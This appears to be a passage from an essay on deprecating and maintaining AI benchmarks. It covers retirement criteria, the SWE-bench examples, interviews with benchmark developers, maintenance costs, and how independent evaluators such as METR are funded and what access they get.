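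Other people can keep quoting a benchmark after a company stops using it. *Deprecating Benchmarks* proposes a formal way to tell people that they should no longer use a benchmark, or part of one, to evaluate current and future models. It lists seven criteria for deciding when to do this.

| Criterion | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores on MMLU near the maximum | Not specified |
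| Contamination | Models have memorised leaked questions | Often partial, such as removing the leaked questions |
| Statistical bias | A model does well by calling every sample normal, because most are | Often partial, such as rebalancing the samples |
| Many labelling errors | Errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions that researchers checked | Partial or full, depending on the number and effect of the errors |
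| Obsolete task | Unscrambling words as a test of reasoning | Usually full |
| Invalid assumptions | Finding one fact in a long text, when real systems have to combine several | Usually full |
| Semantic drift | Language or social conventions have changed since people wrote the labels | Not specified |

The paper deliberately sets no thresholds. It compares the criteria to case law, in which earlier decisions guide later ones. This approach is sensible for something like semantic drift, but a maintainer who finds that 10% of tasks are faulty still won't know whether to repair them or retire the benchmark. The criteria also omit cost. A sound, relevant and difficult benchmark can still be a poor use of money if it informs no decision or duplicates someone else's work.

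The process starts with a regular assessment, in which the maintainer looks at scores, published criticism and users' complaints. The next step is a public report, which should cover:

- which version and tasks people should stop using, and the evidence against them
- when the change takes effect
- what to use instead
- how to interpret old results
- who may still use the benchmark, for example for research
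- whom to contact

The maintainer then announces the decision where the benchmark first appeared, labels it in catalogues and contacts users whose work depends on it.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* includes two sample reports, which describe real faults but use invented dates. The report for the original SWE-bench gives users six months' notice, recommends SWE-bench Verified as the replacement and warns that old results are no longer valid for comparison. The report for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version, gives three months' notice, with a request that users recalculate results without the faulty tasks. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified within a year of the paper's publication, which suggests that a recommended successor should have a review date too.

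If a benchmark's developers are gone, someone else may have to retire it. In one of the paper's scenarios, a university group runs out of money and doesn't answer a government safety institute's request to retire a chemistry benchmark. After a set waiting period, the institute writes the retirement report itself and adds the benchmark to a public list. Developers can appeal, and in another scenario they repair their benchmark and it returns to use. The paper suggests that the European Union's AI Office could keep such a list for safety tests.

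Having outsiders make these decisions would also help with conflicts of interest. *Deprecating Benchmarks* argues that AI companies have little reason to abandon benchmarks that make their models look good. A company also gains when people stop using a benchmark on which its models do badly. Publishing the evidence for retiring a benchmark lets others judge whether its faults are real, as the developers of SWE-Bench Pro did after OpenAI's audit.

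Blocking access to models tested on deprecated benchmarks, which the paper suggests could speed up the benchmarks' retirement, goes too far. A developer may have a good reason to run an old test beside a new one, such as comparing a new model with one that its provider has withdrawn. It would be enough to stop developers from using the old score as evidence that a model is safe or better than its rivals.

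According to the paper, replacing a benchmark should also be cheaper than replacing a training dataset, because people can run the new test on existing models at once. That is true, but replacing an agent benchmark still costs a noticeable amount. If the successor costs the same to run, running five models on it would cost the invented evaluator $18,400. Two staff weeks to write the report, archive the material and notify users would add $8,000. Storing 100 GB afterwards would cost about $120 a year at the price assumed earlier. The maintainer could also publish any private tasks so that outsiders can check them, unless the successor reuses them.

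### Why benchmark developers stop maintaining their work

Developers probably move on from many benchmarks without formally retiring them. The best direct evidence comes from interviews that Li and colleagues conducted between November 2025 and January 2026 with five developers of safety benchmarks, whose work covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. Only the most experienced of the five regularly updated his benchmark.

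The other four knew that benchmarks go out of date. One had seen online communities invent new ways around safeguards, and described his work as trying to catch up with them. But the fresh data he needed to update his mental-health benchmark was hard to get. The original labels had required group training sessions and several rounds of work by clinicians, who struggled to agree on what counted as harm. An update could mean repeating much of this work.

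The developer who lost his incentive because of a lack of feedback had put his benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference. His problem looks much cheaper to fix than the shortage of clinical data. A maintainer can count downloads, search new papers for the benchmark's name and ask users to register. Li and colleagues suggest that standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could collect feedback from companies and pass it on.

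The companies may not be using the benchmarks at all. Interviewees in industry relied on internal tests, user logs and feedback, and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. They kept these evaluations up to date because the results informed their decisions. This fits the idea that people maintain an evaluation when they need its score. However, companies rarely let outsiders check their internal tests.

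Five interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, so the reasons the developers gave are more useful than the four-to-one split. Even if the five had been a random sample, which they weren't, the share of developers who never update their benchmarks could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. All five also worked on safety benchmarks, so the results may not apply to agent benchmarks with public leaderboards and many users. People in interviews tend to present themselves as competent, though, so they would be more likely to exaggerate their maintenance than to hide it.

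### A few well-kept evaluations or many short-lived ones

Developers who can't maintain a benchmark could plan to discard it. Whether that saves money depends mostly on what the tasks cost to make. If each task takes 64 hours at $100 an hour, the hypothetical evaluator would need $640,000 to build another 100. Repairing the existing benchmark and replacing a fifth of its tasks costs $146,000 a year. A disposable benchmark would have to last more than four years without upkeep to be cheaper, and few agent benchmarks seem likely to last that long.

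The result is different for cheap questions. If a person can write and check a question in half an hour, 100 questions cost $5,000, and writing a new set each year costs less than nine of the repairs in the budget. Replacing the set each year also gives developers less time to train for it.

Well-maintained benchmarks let researchers track progress over several years, but they can stay popular for the wrong reasons. *Deprecating Benchmarks* points out that some remain standard because they are associated with an influential model, which makes it harder for better alternatives to catch on. A large maintenance budget could make this worse by giving the maintainers a stake in the benchmark's survival.

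A single benchmark also covers too little. METR's January note reports that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks involving vision than for software and research tasks. Even a perfectly maintained software benchmark would therefore have been very misleading about how well agents could operate a desktop. A rough test of computer use would have revealed a gap that large, but ten more software tasks would not have.

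The best compromise is probably to maintain one benchmark well for the most important decision and supplement it with small, temporary tests. If the invented evaluator wrote 10 new tasks a year instead of 20, it would free $64,000. Tasks that software can check without a human baseline might take 8 hours each to produce, so the money would pay for 80 of them, or four sets of 20 on different subjects. A score near 50% on 20 tasks has a standard error of about 11 points, so it is too imprecise to rank similar models but precise enough to spot a subject where agents fail almost everything. Each set should have an end date from the start, and the evaluator should renew it only if the results have changed a decision.

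METR's November update added tasks that require judgement. Sayash Kapoor, one of the leaders of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed, according to Newsroom America.

### Who can afford to test independently

Hugging Face argues that rising costs are leaving the evaluation of powerful AI to the companies that build it. Testing six models three times each on PaperBench would cost more than $150,000, which few university groups could afford for one comparison. A company that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model could cover the hypothetical evaluator's whole yearly budget with less than 0.6% of that amount.

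This is convincing for small research groups and journalists, but less so for the best-funded nonprofits. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and a separate $600,000 for computing in July. The computing grant would pay for the hypothetical evaluator's runs for more than 13 years at $8 per attempt, or about 16 months at $80.

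METR is funded by donations, including from foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It hasn't accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. Independent testing is therefore possible, but it depends on a few organisations and donors. Coefficient Giving also funds the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, so a change in its priorities could affect several evaluators.

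Public funding would spread that risk, and it suits the parts of the budget that benefit everyone. A government could pay the $146,000 for repairs and new tasks, while anyone who wanted a model tested paid the $11,680 for that model. Charging AI companies directly would create a conflict of interest, because an evaluator might hesitate to upset a regular customer. In *Quick takes*, a post about METR's fundraising, Elizabeth Barnes wrote that METR had never accepted payment from the leading companies for running evaluations. The conflict would be smaller if companies paid into a common fund and had no say over which models get tested. Governments have interests of their own, so public money works best alongside other sources.

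Organisations can save money without a new funder by sharing runs. Hugging Face describes how a company, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to test the same models. If four organisations shared the hypothetical evaluation, each would pay $71,540 instead of $286,160. But an error such as a faulty grader could then mislead all four, so each should keep enough money to rerun a few dozen tasks on its own.

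Free access from AI companies is already common. METR uses a significant amount of free tokens, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard received credits from OpenAI and Google. Such credits can cover only the cost of runs, not the work of repairing tasks. Runs account for 15% of the invented budget in the starting case and 65% when attempts cost $80 each.

Credits can also distort which models get tested. An evaluator that can test one company's models for free but must pay $36,800 to test each of another's will be tempted to test more of the free ones. It can guard against this by choosing the models before asking for credits and keeping enough money to pay for the tests if a company refuses. It should also disclose what each company provided.

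Evaluators can't buy access to everything they need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had taken no money from the company, but readers still had to trust its judgement on much of the evidence.

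METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic removed anything and whether the findings depended on the removed material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An evaluator should negotiate terms like these before starting work, because a company has much less reason to agree after seeing the results.
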